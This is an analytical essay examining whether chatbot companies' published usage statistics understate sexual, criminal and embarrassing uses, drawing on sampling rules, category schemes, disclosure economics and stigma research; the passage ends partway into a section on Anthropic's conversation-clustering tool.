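# Do AI companies underreport sexual, criminal and embarrassing uses of their products?

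## What do AI companies publish about use, and which uses are stigmatized?

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Microsoft (Copilot), keep records of what people type into them and occasionally publish statistics based on those records. These statistics are influential because outsiders have few other sources of information. Some researchers suspect that the statistics omit or understate sexual, criminal and embarrassing uses.

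In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (June 2026), Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, of the University of Washington and the University of Colorado Boulder, wrote that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic "lack any mention of erotic or pornographic content". They noted that press coverage, earlier research and OpenAI's own plans for erotic features all suggest that people use chatbots for it. They conceded that the companies may have included erotic chats in a broader category, but still concluded that the companies are not being forthright and have little financial reason to be. It remains to be settled whether the complaint is true and, if so, what it would show about the companies.

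The claim is too strong if it covers everything the companies have published. A year earlier, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) had reported that romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of conversations on Claude.ai. But Anthropic first excluded conversations meant to produce a piece of writing, including stories, so a request for an erotic short story would normally not have been counted. The figure may therefore leave out much of what Gupta and colleagues had in mind.

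### Three kinds of disclosure

A usage report is a company's published study of what people do with its product, given as shares of conversations or messages. The best known is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, in which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a sample of conversations by topic. They found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans and emphasizes the economic value that ChatGPT creates. In February 2026 the company began publishing usage data in a regular series called Signals. OpenAI (2026) said the series was for workers, educators, policymakers, researchers and journalists, and promised quarterly updates. The latest, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), covers use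 through September 2026 and excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Economic Index. Anthropic (2026) said in the March 2026 edition that it aims to understand AI's economic effects early enough for researchers and policymakers to prepare. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude's output into more than 30 kinds and also examined how people use Claude in their private lives in some detail. People ask for recipes around six in the evening and for sleep advice around five in the morning, and they seek emotional support and ask medical questions more often at weekends. Fanfiction, worldbuilding and poetry are the main kinds of personal creative writing. Some fanfiction is erotic, but the main text of the June edition has no category for sexual content.

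Microsoft has published similar work on Copilot. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares one study from each company, with about 200,000 conversations for Microsoft and about a million each for the other two. All three studies matched conversations to O\*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks that make up occupations. This partly explains why they don't report sexual use. O\*NET has no entry for erotica, and the nearest activity is probably "Develop news, entertainment, or artistic content".

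In an enforcement report, unlike a usage report, a company describes misuse it detected, accounts it banned or cases it passed to the authorities, partly to warn others and partly to show that it polices its product. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described how Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is a tool that has a model summarise and group conversations so that no person needs to read them. It also produced the paper's ranking of everyday uses, with coding at the top. A company can therefore learn about ordinary use and abuse from one system but report them separately, with percentages in the usage report and individual cases in the enforcement report, so the two cannot be added together.

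Finally, US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which publishes totals by company. The law does not require services to search for this material, so a high total can mean a lot of abuse or a diligent search.

No comparable duty applies to the usage reports. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that companies face competitive pressure to keep usage data to themselves even when releasing it would serve the public. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a September study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its title with OpenAI's paper, objects that the companies apply fixed categories and release only summary statistics that nobody else can re-analyse. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the journalist Eileen Guo reported that Anka Reuel, a Stanford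 researcher who co-leads a project to pool conversations donated by users, told her of the companies' data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

### Stigma on the user and stigma on the company

A stigmatized use of AI is one that would embarrass or discredit the user, the company or both if it became known.

It matters whether a use embarrasses the user, the company or both. A person who asks a chatbot about a genital rash may dread anyone finding out, while the company loses nothing and might even advertise that people trust it with their health. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay may know that half the class did the same and feel little shame, but a company that sells to universities probably would not want to publish how common this is. Erotic roleplay often embarrasses both the user and the company. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*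 (2026), which draws on posts by people who feel hooked on chatbots, describes users who explore sexual interests with a bot because they fear that other people would find those interests unacceptable.

The two kinds of stigma also distort the record at different stages. Embarrassed users delete chats or take them to another product before the company counts anything. The company's own embarrassment affects the record later, when its staff decide what to measure and publish. Even a company with no wish to hide anything would therefore lack data on the uses that its users hid.

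Stigmatized uses fall into three rough groups. Sexual uses include erotic stories, sexual roleplay, sexual images and plain questions about sex. Criminal uses include fraud and malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) singles out two others, sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images, which overwhelmingly depict women and girls. These two are also sexual, but a total that combined them with consensual erotica would be of very little use. Embarrassing uses, the most loosely defined group, include companionship, emotional dependence on a chatbot, cheating on coursework, and health questions that people are ashamed to ask a doctor.

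Much of this is legal and harms nobody. An adult who has a chatbot write erotica breaks no law in most countries, though on Claude they would break Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibits sexually explicit content. Questions about abortion can be hard to classify, because the same question can be routine in one American state and risky to have on record in another. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) covers women who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, and notes that people outside the companies don't quite know how moderation rules treat abortion where it is a crime. A gap in the figures therefore doesn't by itself indicate hidden harm.

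A company underreports a use when it publishes a figure below the true one, or no figure, whether or not it intends to. This definition excludes motive because motive is much harder to establish than a gap in the figures. A company that publishes a low figure for a use that is rare on its product is not underreporting. This may be the case for sexual and romantic roleplay on Claude, since Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it.

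### Four ways for a use to go missing

**Some stigmatized use is never sampled.** In February 2026 OpenAI said its Signals sample excludes deleted conversations, everything from deactivated or banned accounts, users who give an age under 18, and users who have opted out of having their messages train models. Each rule has a respectable reason, usually privacy, but together they also remove erotic chats that people delete out of shame and conversations from accounts banned for fraud.

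**It is filtered out.** The conversation enters the sample, but an exclusion rule removes it before uses are counted, as happened to the stories in Anthropic's 2025 study. Academics do this too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of how chatbots fail their users, draws on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. It starts from 478,498 English conversations and discards those tagged as explicit or adversarial before taking its sample of 100,000. A study of failures isn't meant to protect a brand, so the same omission can arise without a commercial motive.

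**Sexual use is merged into broader categories.** OpenAI published the category scheme behind Signals in February 2026. None of its 24 labels is sexual. The classifier's instructions list the message "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" as an example of games and role play, alongside a request to talk to a Klingon. An erotic story would presumably count as fiction, which OpenAI groups under Writing with translation and the editing of users' own drafts. *Me and My Bot* (2026), an outside study of Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, has the same problem. It gives each post one main topic, so a post about companionship that also described erotic roleplay counted as companionship. Sex was the main topic of less than 8% of posts about relationships, but that figure leaves out posts that mentioned sex but were mainly about something else.

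**OpenAI counts some uses that it does not publish separately.** Its classifier gives each sampled message one of 24 labels, but the February files contained only seven broad topics. Games and role play were included in "Self-expression", along with greetings and talk about relationships. OpenAI published more detail in 2025. The United Nations University's summary of that year's study gives 0.4% of messages for games and role play and 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection. Privacy rules can also keep uses out of the published data. Signals and Clio both apply an aggregation threshold, which is the minimum number of users or conversations a group must contain before a company publishes it. Rare uses are the most likely to fall below it.

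Some of these gaps are easier to fix than others. OpenAI could relabel messages or add a column to a file to release figures that it merged or didn't publish, but neither step would recover conversations that were never in the sample.

### Two per cent of what?

Even a complete count can mislead readers who don't notice whether a percentage refers to users, messages or something else. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might have 1,000 users who send 10,000 messages in a week. If 20 of those users each send 100 messages, all for erotic roleplay, and nobody else uses it that way, erotic roleplay accounts for 2% of users but 20% of messages.

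Now suppose that roleplay conversations run to 50 messages and all others to four. Roleplayers have 40 conversations in total and everyone else has 2,000, so roleplay's share of conversations is again 2%. If roleplay messages are also three times as long as the rest, their share of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, is about 43%. All four figures are correct, so a company could quote the share of conversations to look respectable, and a critic could quote the share of tokens to suggest a scandal.

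OpenAI has changed how it samples messages. For the 2025 paper, it drew conversations at random and then picked one message from each, so a long conversation counted no more than a short one. For Signals, it draws messages directly, so a conversation of 50 messages has 50 chances of selection. On the invented chatbot, the old procedure would give about 2% and the new one 20%, even if people used it in the same way. OpenAI noted only that the switch causes some variation in the shares it reports.

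Heavy users can greatly change the measured share of a use. In WildChat, Gupta and colleagues found that fiction fell from 34% of English conversations to 7.1% when they counted only one conversation per user. The capped figure is a better measure of how common a use is among users, while the uncapped one is a better measure of how much of the system's activity it accounts for.

A small share of use can also be a large number of messages. The United Nations University puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so the 0.4% classed as games and role play is about 10 million messages a day. The published category does not show how many of them are sexual.

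## What does research on stigma and self-reporting lead us to expect?

Apart from Anthropic's 2025 figure for roleplay, the companies' usage reports give no number for sexual use. Economists who study disclosure say readers should assume the worst about a missing figure. Research on stigmatised organisations, and studies that checked self-reported counts against other records, suggest that this is too simple. None of this work is about AI companies, so it gives reasons to expect certain patterns in their figures but no evidence that the patterns are there.

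### When silence gives a company away

The American economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the harsh argument in 1981. Grossman's version concerned sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it, for example with a warranty. Economists call the argument "unravelling" because it starts by supposing that every seller stays silent and concludes that none of them gains by it.

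Suppose stigmatized uses make up 2% of use at one chatbot company, 10% at a second and 30% at a third. Each company knows its own share and wants the public to believe it is low. Companies may stay silent but may not lie, and readers know the three shares but not which company has which. If all three stay silent, a sensible reader guesses the average, 14%, for each. The 2% company can lower that guess by 12 points by publishing, and the 10% company can lower it by four. Once both have published, readers know that the silent company's share is 30%, so it loses nothing by publishing too.

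The 10% company might hesitate to disclose its rate for a gain of four points. But if the 2% company discloses first, the average of the remaining two rises to 20%, and the 10% company would gain ten points by disclosing.

The same reasoning works for any number of companies. Let *s* be the share that readers attribute to a company that says nothing. Every company with a true share below *s* gains by publishing, so the silent ones all have shares of *s* or more. Readers' guess is correct only if it equals the average of that silent group:

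*s* = E[*x* | *x* ≥ *s*]

where *x* is a company's true share. But the average of a group is higher than its lowest member unless all the members are equal. Readers who notice this raise *s*, the best of the silent companies then publishes, and the process repeats until *s* reaches the highest share that any company could have.

If all of this held for chatbots, the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotica would have been enough for Gupta and colleagues to show that there was a lot of it.

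### Where the argument fails

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model drops the assumption that disclosure is free. In it, a manager knows something about a firm's value and must pay to reveal it. The manager sets a threshold, publishes news that is better than the threshold and withholds the rest, as Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of course slides on the model. The manager withholds news only because disclosing it has a cost.

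In the example, suppose publishing harms a company as much as an 11-point rise in its perceived share would. The 2% company still publishes, because doing so lowers its perceived share by 12 points. Readers then assume that any silent company has a 20% share. The 10% company could lower its perceived share by only ten points, which isn't enough to outweigh the harm, so it stays silent, and readers never learn which of the two silent companies has 10% and which has 30%. Companies disclose more when readers are more suspicious at the start. If readers had assumed 30% for any silent company, publishing would have lowered the 10% company's perceived share by 20 points, and it would have published.

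Accountants usually take the harm from disclosure to be that it gives competitors useful information. The harm can't be the embarrassment of a high number, because the model already includes that.

That explanation doesn't cover information that is of no use to competitors, which managers also withhold. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) addresses this case with the example of an annual earnings forecast, whose release would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings. Dye's explanation was that investors can't be sure the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news.

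Suppose each of the three companies has an even chance of never having measured its stigmatized use, and readers know this. A company that has measured 2% or 10% publishes. A silent company therefore either has no figure, in which case its expected share is 14%, or knows its share is 30%. The first case is three times as likely, so readers who reason perfectly estimate a silent company's share at 18%. They underestimate the company that knows its share is 30% by 12 points and, on average, overestimate companies that really don't know.

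Both of these failures occur even when readers are perfectly rational. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether they are, using a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from one to five and chose whether to show it to another player, who then had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the guesser earned more when it was accurate. Players showed high numbers and withheld low ones, as the theory predicts, but many guessers guessed too high when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback about what the withheld numbers had been. The players who withheld numbers expected these high guesses, and on average their expectations were accurate.

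If such readers keep assuming 14% when a company reports nothing, the 30% company benefits because they underestimate its figure by 16 points.

The game was simple and the stakes were small, and a professional analyst might do better than the guessers did. But the guessers could see when the other player had declined to show a number, whereas someone reading a usage report with no category for sexual use has to think of that category before suspecting that it was left out. The reader also doesn't get the repeated feedback that helped in the laboratory, because the true figure hardly ever becomes public.

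### Do chatbot companies meet these conditions?

Publishing one more figure would cost OpenAI little, because it already runs a classifier over sampled messages for its Signals series and could add a label. The commercial cost is harder to judge. Competitors would learn from a published figure for erotica how large that market is, and the figure might produce headlines linking the company to porn whether it was 2% or 30%. Verrecchia's condition probably holds, but nobody outside the companies knows how large these costs are, so the margin is unknown.

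Dye's condition fits OpenAI well. Its category scheme has no sexual label, so the Signals data can't show what share of use is sexual. OpenAI may have that figure from another source, such as the systems it uses to enforce its rules, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. The condition fits Anthropic less well, because its roleplay figure showed that it can measure at least that much.

In Dye's model, a manager lacks information by chance, but a chatbot company writes its own category scheme. If it suspects that a number would be embarrassing, it can avoid collecting it and then truthfully say that it doesn't know. The model shows only that a company would benefit from doing this, not that any company has done it.

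Unravelling seems to have begun in 2025 and stopped by 2026. Anthropic published its very low roleplay figure in 2025, much as the 2% company would. Later that year, OpenAI's study gave separate figures for role play and for relationships, though neither isolated sexual use. In February 2026, OpenAI's Signals files merged the two into a broader topic. In the theory, companies only move towards disclosure, so it doesn't explain why a company would publish less detail than before.

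Anthropic's low figure also depended on its choice to leave out requests for stories. The unravelling argument assumes that every company reports the same quantity and that readers can trust the result, but another company could count users where Anthropic counted conversations, or leave out messages that its filters blocked. With enough freedom over definitions, even a company with a high share can find a measure on which it looks like the 2% company. Outsiders also cannot check the numbers.

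Silence about sexual use is therefore weak evidence that such use is common. It should raise a reader's estimate somewhat, as it did from 14% to 18% in the example, but not to 30%.

### Companies that live with stigma

In disclosure theory, embarrassment is a penalty that rises with a number. Management researchers have studied more closely what people hold against an organisation and how it responds.

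*Against all odds* (Hudson, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of organisational stigma. Event stigma follows something that happened, such as an oil spill or an accounting fraud, and the organisation can recover from it. Core stigma attaches to what the organisation is or does, as with a tobacco company, and Hudson considered it nonrecoverable. An apology or a new safety officer won't satisfy critics who object to the product itself.

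An app that sells erotic roleplay has something close to core stigma. A criminal using ChatGPT to write phishing emails is an event, and OpenAI can respond by banning the account and announcing the ban. Consensual sexual use of a general-purpose chatbot fits neither category well, because it is ongoing but isn't what the company says the product is for. Regularly publishing the percentage of use that is sexual could bring the company closer to core stigma, because erotica would become an officially acknowledged use of the chatbot. On this reasoning, a company would be more willing to describe a crime it stopped than to publish a routine figure for legal erotica, even though the crime is worse.

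Organisations with core stigma survive partly by staying out of sight. Hudson and Okhuysen (2009), in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, described how men's bathhouses, where men meet other men for sex, avoid hostile attention and keep their stigma from spreading to customers, suppliers, regulators and others they deal with. The researchers called this spread stigma transfer. Chatbot companies also have partners to protect. A university that buys licences for its students, or a bank that builds a help desk on a company's model, might not like to see its kind of use listed in the same table as erotica.

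This suggests that companies that depend on business customers will say less about sexual use than companies that sell mainly to individuals. But evidence about bathhouses may not apply to software firms worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike a bathhouse, OpenAI can't keep its name out of the newspapers and can control only which facts they get.

Hudson, Patterson and Dong (2025) emphasise in *Organizational Stigma*, a survey of this literature, that stigma depends on the judgement of a particular audience, and that audiences differ. A high figure for companionship might alarm a regulator but please an investor looking for loyal users. If so, it is wrong to assume that every company wants to report low figures for every sensitive use, and a company could even exaggerate a use that others would hide.

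Academics have their own reasons to avoid the subject. In a 2014 Social Science Space article introducing their work on organisational stigma, researchers argued that their field puts up structural barriers to studying taboo topics and that knowledge suffers as a result. The study of chatbot failures that discarded explicit conversations before drawing its sample is a small example of the gaps that can result, whatever the reason for discarding them. Academic studies are one of the few things to compare the companies' figures with, so if both leave out sexual use, agreement between them is very weak evidence that the figures are complete.

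### Silence about good news, and selective openness

Companies sometimes keep quiet about their achievements as well as their failings. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) looked at firms that had earned a place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with strong environmental and social records, and asked why some did not publicise it. They attributed the silence to a fear of looking hypocritical. A firm that publicises its place in the index invites people to examine its environmental record, and a firm with something awkward in that record may prefer to go without the praise.

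An AI company could be in the same position. If it publishes good evidence that few teenagers use its chatbot for sexual roleplay, journalists will look for the teenagers who do, and each one they find will make the company look dishonest as well as careless. In a blog post about the study, Carlos and his co-author warned policymakers and activists that close monitoring of companies could stifle the practices it was meant to encourage. A usage statistic is very different from a certificate, though, because the index provider already knew the fact that firms in the study were withholding, whereas nobody outside a chatbot company has the facts it withholds.

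Other research gives a more favourable view of scrutiny. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel studied 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, when many large firms were beginning to publish environmental figures. They examined which companies disclosed selectively by publishing their relatively harmless figures and leaving out the damaging ones.

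Their measure is the share of a company's relevant environmental indicators that it publishes, minus the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators account for. A positive score means that the company has published a lot of figures but not the ones that matter most. In their example, a railroad publishes figures for 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants, or 81%. Those 22 cause 51% of its environmental damage, and the five it left out cause the other 49%. Its score is 0.81 minus 0.51, or 0.30. A company that published figures for only its worst pollutants would score below zero.

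More damaging companies disclosed less selectively, especially in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to international norms of openness. This fits the view that dirty companies are less selective because they attract the most attention from activists and journalists, who might catch them at it. The opposite result was also plausible, because these companies have the most to hide. The 2016 journal version of *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, which added Yanhua Zhou as an author, uses the same panel of companies and again presents scrutiny as a check on selective disclosure.

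The method has some weaknesses that matter for chatbots. The researchers bought their estimates of environmental damage from Trucost, a research firm, which worked largely from each company's revenue in each of 464 industries and typical emissions for those industries. A company that was unusually clean or dirty for its industry could therefore get the wrong score. The way the score is calculated may also produce part of the result. Greenhouse gases cause most of the damage in steel and cement, so a steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions appears to disclose most of its damage. The researchers controlled for industry, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Companies also did not receive scrutiny at random, so something else about the more open countries could explain the difference.

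A company that publishes nothing scores zero on this measure, the same as a company that publishes everything. Marquis and Toffel got nearly identical results when they excluded companies that publish nothing, but the scoring is relevant to AI because only a company that publishes something can disclose selectively. Gupta and colleagues complained about OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish far more about how their products are used than most chatbot companies do.

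In principle, someone could score a usage report in the same way, by listing all the uses of a chatbot, weighting each by how common and how sensitive it is, and calculating how much of the total weight the published categories cover. But Trucost could get its weights from pollution registers and economic models that did not depend on what the companies chose to publish. Nobody has comparable sources for chatbots, and the dispute is about how large those weights are.

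### Three self-reported counts that researchers could check

Studies of selective disclosure show what organisations leave out. Finding out whether the numbers they do publish are too low is harder, because it requires another record of the same events. Researchers have found such a record, or a reasonable substitute, for campus sexual assaults, workplace injuries and toxic emissions.

The Clery Act requires American colleges that take part in federal student aid programmes to publish yearly counts of crimes on and around campus, which the US Department of Education occasionally audits. In *Concealing Campus Sexual Assault* (2015), the law professor Corey Rayburn Yung compared what 31 universities reported before, during and after such audits. Reported sexual assaults rose by about 44% during the audits. Afterwards they fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from the one before the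 audits, even at universities that had been fined.

If the count under audit is correct, the ordinary count leaves out about three in every ten sexual assaults that it should include. Yung ran the same comparison for aggravated assault, robbery and burglary and found no significant change. If universities had simply kept better records for the auditors, they would presumably have reported more burglaries too. The undercount therefore seems to be specific to sexual assault, the crime that most embarrasses a university.

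Other explanations are possible. The Department of Education doesn't choose universities to audit at random, and an audit may follow a scandal. Publicity about a scandal could encourage more victims to come forward, which would raise the count of sexual assaults but not of burglaries. During an audit, nervous officials might also count doubtful cases that they would be right to leave out in a normal year. And 31 universities is a small sample. The fall after the audits fits Yung's explanation well, but it could also have happened because publicity about a scandal faded.

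In *Organizational injury rate underreporting* (2008), Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti compared the injury logs of 38 contractors at one large construction site in the north-western United States with medical claims from the site's shared insurance programme. Federal rules required each contractor to keep a log. The logs showed 3.11 injuries per 100 workers, and the insurance records revealed another 10.90 per 100 that should have been logged. More than three-quarters of the injuries that belonged in the logs were therefore missing.

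The researchers also surveyed 1,390 of the workers about how seriously their employers took safety. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of eligible injuries, and those with a good one had left out 47%. This runs opposite to Marquis and Toffel's data, in which the dirtiest companies were more open. Scrutiny may explain the difference, because activists watch big polluters closely, while hardly anyone outside a building site knows which subcontractors are careless. That is only a guess, and one site in one industry can't settle it. The exact gap between 81% and 47% also depends partly on how the researchers judged which medical claims met the federal definition of a recordable injury.

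Even the insurance records probably undercounted injuries, since a worker who tells nobody about an injury doesn't file a claim. In a 2010 survey of 425 workers in five industries, Probst and Armando Estrada found that workers had kept more accidents to themselves than they had reported to their employers. The official count therefore leaves out both the injuries workers don't report and the ones employers don't log. Chatbot figures may be too low for similar reasons. If embarrassed users delete half of their sexual conversations, and the company's categories then hide half of the rest, the published figure would include only a quarter of the real total, and the company would be responsible for only the second loss.

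Large American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, and many reported big reductions after it began. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these reports with readings from the US Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). The monitors did not always show matching reductions.

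De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the digits of the reported numbers. In many collections of naturally occurring figures, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. Invented or manipulated figures often don't follow it. Reported releases of lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit the pattern, which de Marchi and Hamilton took as a sign that plants may have reported them inaccurately.

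This is the weakest of the three comparisons. An air monitor also picks up chemicals from cars, small workshops and the next town, and its readings change with the weather, so it can miss a real reduction at one plant. Many plants estimate their releases with a formula, and formulas or rounding can produce unusual digit patterns without dishonesty. The digit test wouldn't work for chatbots, because a usage report contains too few numbers. But the study is a reason to be cautious about reported improvements. If OpenAI or Anthropic announced that some stigmatized use had fallen by half, users might have changed their behaviour, or the company might have changed how it counts. Counting methods can easily change, as OpenAI's did when it switched from sampling conversations to sampling messages.

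All three groups of organisations were legally required to publish the figure, so a university that wanted to hide an assault had to miscount it. An AI company with no such duty can legally leave out the category, which is easier and safer than miscounting. The gaps in these studies, about three in ten assaults in one and more than three-quarters of injuries in another, therefore don't show how large any gap in the AI figures might be.

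### What the companies' figures should look like

If stigma affects what AI companies publish, omissions should be much more common than false numbers, and they should depend more on how embarrassing a use is than on how rare it is. Usage reports often leave out rare uses for innocent reasons, such as an aggregation threshold, so the fair comparison is between a stigmatized use and an unstigmatized one that is equally common. Suppose erotica and a harmless hobby each make up 0.5% of messages. If a company's report has no separate figure for either, rarity may well be the reason, but it can't be if only erotica is missing.

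Comparing companies' figures with independent records offers a similar test. Every source of chatbot conversations has its biases, so a company's figure for coding will differ from an outsider's even if both report honestly. Yung's use of burglaries as a comparison suggests how to allow for this. If companies underreport sexual use, the gap between their figures and the independent ones should be larger for sexual use than for coding or translation. If the gaps are about the same, the likely cause is a difference between the samples.

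If unravelling occurs, we should expect the companies with the lowest shares to publish first and most precisely, probably with a definition that suits them. Marquis and Toffel's results suggest that the best-known companies will be the least selective, because they have the most critics. These predictions could conflict for OpenAI, which has the most famous chatbot and may well have more sexual use than Anthropic. Under unravelling it would stay quiet, while scrutiny would push it to publish. It would be good evidence that scrutiny matters if companies' figures became more complete when outsiders obtained their own data, and less complete when attention moved elsewhere.

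Criminal misuse could instead be among the most publicised uses of AI, because a company that catches a fraudster can present the fraud as proof of its competence, much as police forces display the drugs they have seized. Hudson's distinction supports this prediction, since a banned account is an event that the company has dealt with. The same reasoning doesn't apply to consensual erotica unless the company's rules forbid it, because otherwise there is no misuse to catch.

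The two ideas are compatible if companies publicise individual cases but not rates. Their enforcement reports would then describe in detail the criminals they stopped, preferably early, and rarely estimate how many they missed. Counting published cases can't test this, because a company that conceals most of its criminal use could publish the same number as a company that has very little. Testing it requires an estimate of the misuse the company failed to stop, which a company that wants to look competent has little reason to supply.

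## Where do stigmatized uses drop out before a figure is published?

Suppose an adult asks ChatGPT for an erotic story, then asks for a more explicit ending, and then chats with one of the characters. These messages can affect a published percentage only if they get through a sampling procedure, a classifier and several privacy safeguards. None of OpenAI's published rules for these steps mentions sex, and most of them exist for reasons unrelated to it.

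A filtering rule changes the share of sexual use only if it removes sexual conversations at a different rate from others. For example, removing half of all conversations at random would not change the share of any use.

### Getting into the sample

For Signals, OpenAI drew 100,000 messages at random for each month from July 2024 to December 2025. According to the February 2026 version of *Download data and methodology*, the web page that accompanies the data, OpenAI leaves the erotic story out of the draw if the user deletes it, opts out of model training, gives an age under 18, or loses or closes the account.

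Deleting a chat removes one conversation, whereas an opt-out or a ban removes everything the person wrote. If OpenAI bans a fraudster who also used ChatGPT for recipes, the sample loses the recipes too, so fraud's share of the sample falls less than it would if only the fraud chats were removed. Banning an account used only for fraud has no such offset. Better enforcement therefore makes misuse look rarer in the usage data. If OpenAI banned every fraudster before drawing its sample, Signals would show no fraud, however much there had been.

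The effect of the opt-out is harder to guess. People who write erotica may be more likely to opt out because they worry about who might read it, but so may lawyers and programmers with confidential work.

OpenAI did not mention temporary chats, which are kept out of the user's history. They may count as deleted, as opted out or as neither, and they are an obvious choice for someone who wants an erotic story and no trace of it. People who use ChatGPT without logging in are probably missing as well, because OpenAI's data dictionary for the February files described the messages as coming from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, and these people are not using an account.

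OpenAI has not given the same list of exclusions everywhere. In its February overview of Signals, OpenAI said it excluded minors and opt-outs to protect users, but did not mention deleted chats or banned accounts. By October 2026 the methodology page, *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), no longer had a list and referred readers to a data dictionary for the details. The full list above is from February, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

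The same rules probably applied to OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, because the only difference OpenAI pointed out between the two methods was the switch from sampling conversations to sampling messages. Its abstract calls the sample "representative", but if the rules did apply, the sample could represent only the conversations left after the exclusions.

OpenAI's logging system captured a varying fraction of messages over time, so OpenAI weighted each day's messages in the Signals sample to restore that day's true share of the month's traffic. No weight was above 1.5. OpenAI described no similar correction for the conversations its rules remove.

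### Whole products left out

OpenAI warns that leaving business accounts and Codex out of the individual Signals data probably makes business and technical uses look rarer than they are. The same omission makes sexual use look more common than it is, since few people ask for erotica on their employer's account.

Other companies send their own customers' conversations to a model through programming interfaces, and a company that sells AI companions could build its whole product this way. Signals would include none of those conversations, because it covers only messages in ChatGPT itself.

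In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues left business plans and the API out of their published results, although Anthropic's safety staff ran the same tool on some API traffic. By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting use of its own API separately from chat in the Economic Index.

### Matching conversations to jobs

The Economic Index series began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), and its task figures still reflect that question. Claude matches conversations to the roughly 20,000 task statements in O\*NET. Because there are too many to choose from at once, it starts with broad groups of tasks and narrows them down to a single task.

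A relevance filter removes conversations that do not concern an occupational task, so percentages calculated afterwards are shares of only the remaining conversations. If coding made up 30% of all conversations and the filter removed a quarter of them, none about coding, then coding would make up 40% of the rest. A reader who saw only the 40% could not tell whether the removed conversations involved homework, small talk or sex.

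The erotic story might pass this filter, because people write fiction for a living, but the chat with the character probably would not. The AI Observatory, an outside project, has tested the filter on other conversations.

Later editions make up for some of this. In January 2026 Anthropic reported separate totals for personal, educational and work uses of Claude, but the personal total doesn't distinguish sexual roleplay from recipes or medical questions.

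OpenAI also matches American users' messages to O\*NET, but it keeps the messages that don't fit. A model chooses from 332 broader work activities or returns a code for "Unclear" if none fits. In one example from the model's instructions, a greeting followed by a question about the weather gets that code. OpenAI can therefore count the messages that match no work activity, though the code alone doesn't show what they were about.

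### Where the erotic story lands

OpenAI's main category scheme covers all sampled messages, work-related or not. The table lists the scheme's 24 labels under the seven topics that OpenAI published in February. The right-hand column is inferred from the labels and OpenAI's examples.

| Published topic | Labels it combines | Stigmatized uses that would probably land there |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Editing the user's text; personal messages; translation; arguments and summaries; fiction | An erotic story, a phishing email, a student's essay |
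| Self-expression | Greetings and small talk; relationships and personal reflection; games and role play | Sexual roleplay, an AI girlfriend |
| Practical guidance | How-to advice; tutoring; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty and self-care | A question about a genital rash |
| Seeking information | Specific facts; products to buy; cooking | A question about abortion law |
| Multimedia | Creating images; analysing images; other media | A request for a nude picture |
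| Technical help | Mathematics; data analysis; programming | Malware |
| Other/Unknown | Questions about the model; other; unclear | A question about whether the model will write porn |

OpenAI's classifier labels one message at a time. It receives up to ten earlier messages as context, and OpenAI truncates any message longer than 5,000 characters. If a user asks for an erotic story and then for a more explicit ending, the second request could be labeled as fiction or as editing, but both belong to Writing. Once the user starts talking to a character from the story, the label probably changes to games and role play, which belongs to Self-expression. The published figures would then split the erotica between two topics whose names don't suggest sex.

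OpenAI's scheme has labels for cooking and health but not for religion or politics. OpenAI could reasonably defend labelling an erotic story as fiction, like a murder mystery, by saying that the scheme records what people want the chatbot to do, whatever the subject. The cooking and health labels don't follow that principle, because they name subjects.

OpenAI also told the model that the label "other" "should be pretty rare", so a sexual message will usually end up under one of the ordinary labels. OpenAI tested the classifier by comparing its labels with human judgements of WildChat conversations. That test measures how closely the model applies the labels as people would, so it can't show that a label is missing from the list.

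### How Anthropic Insights sorts conversations

Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, can find uses that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how it currently works, and the 2024 Clio paper contains the original instructions to the models.

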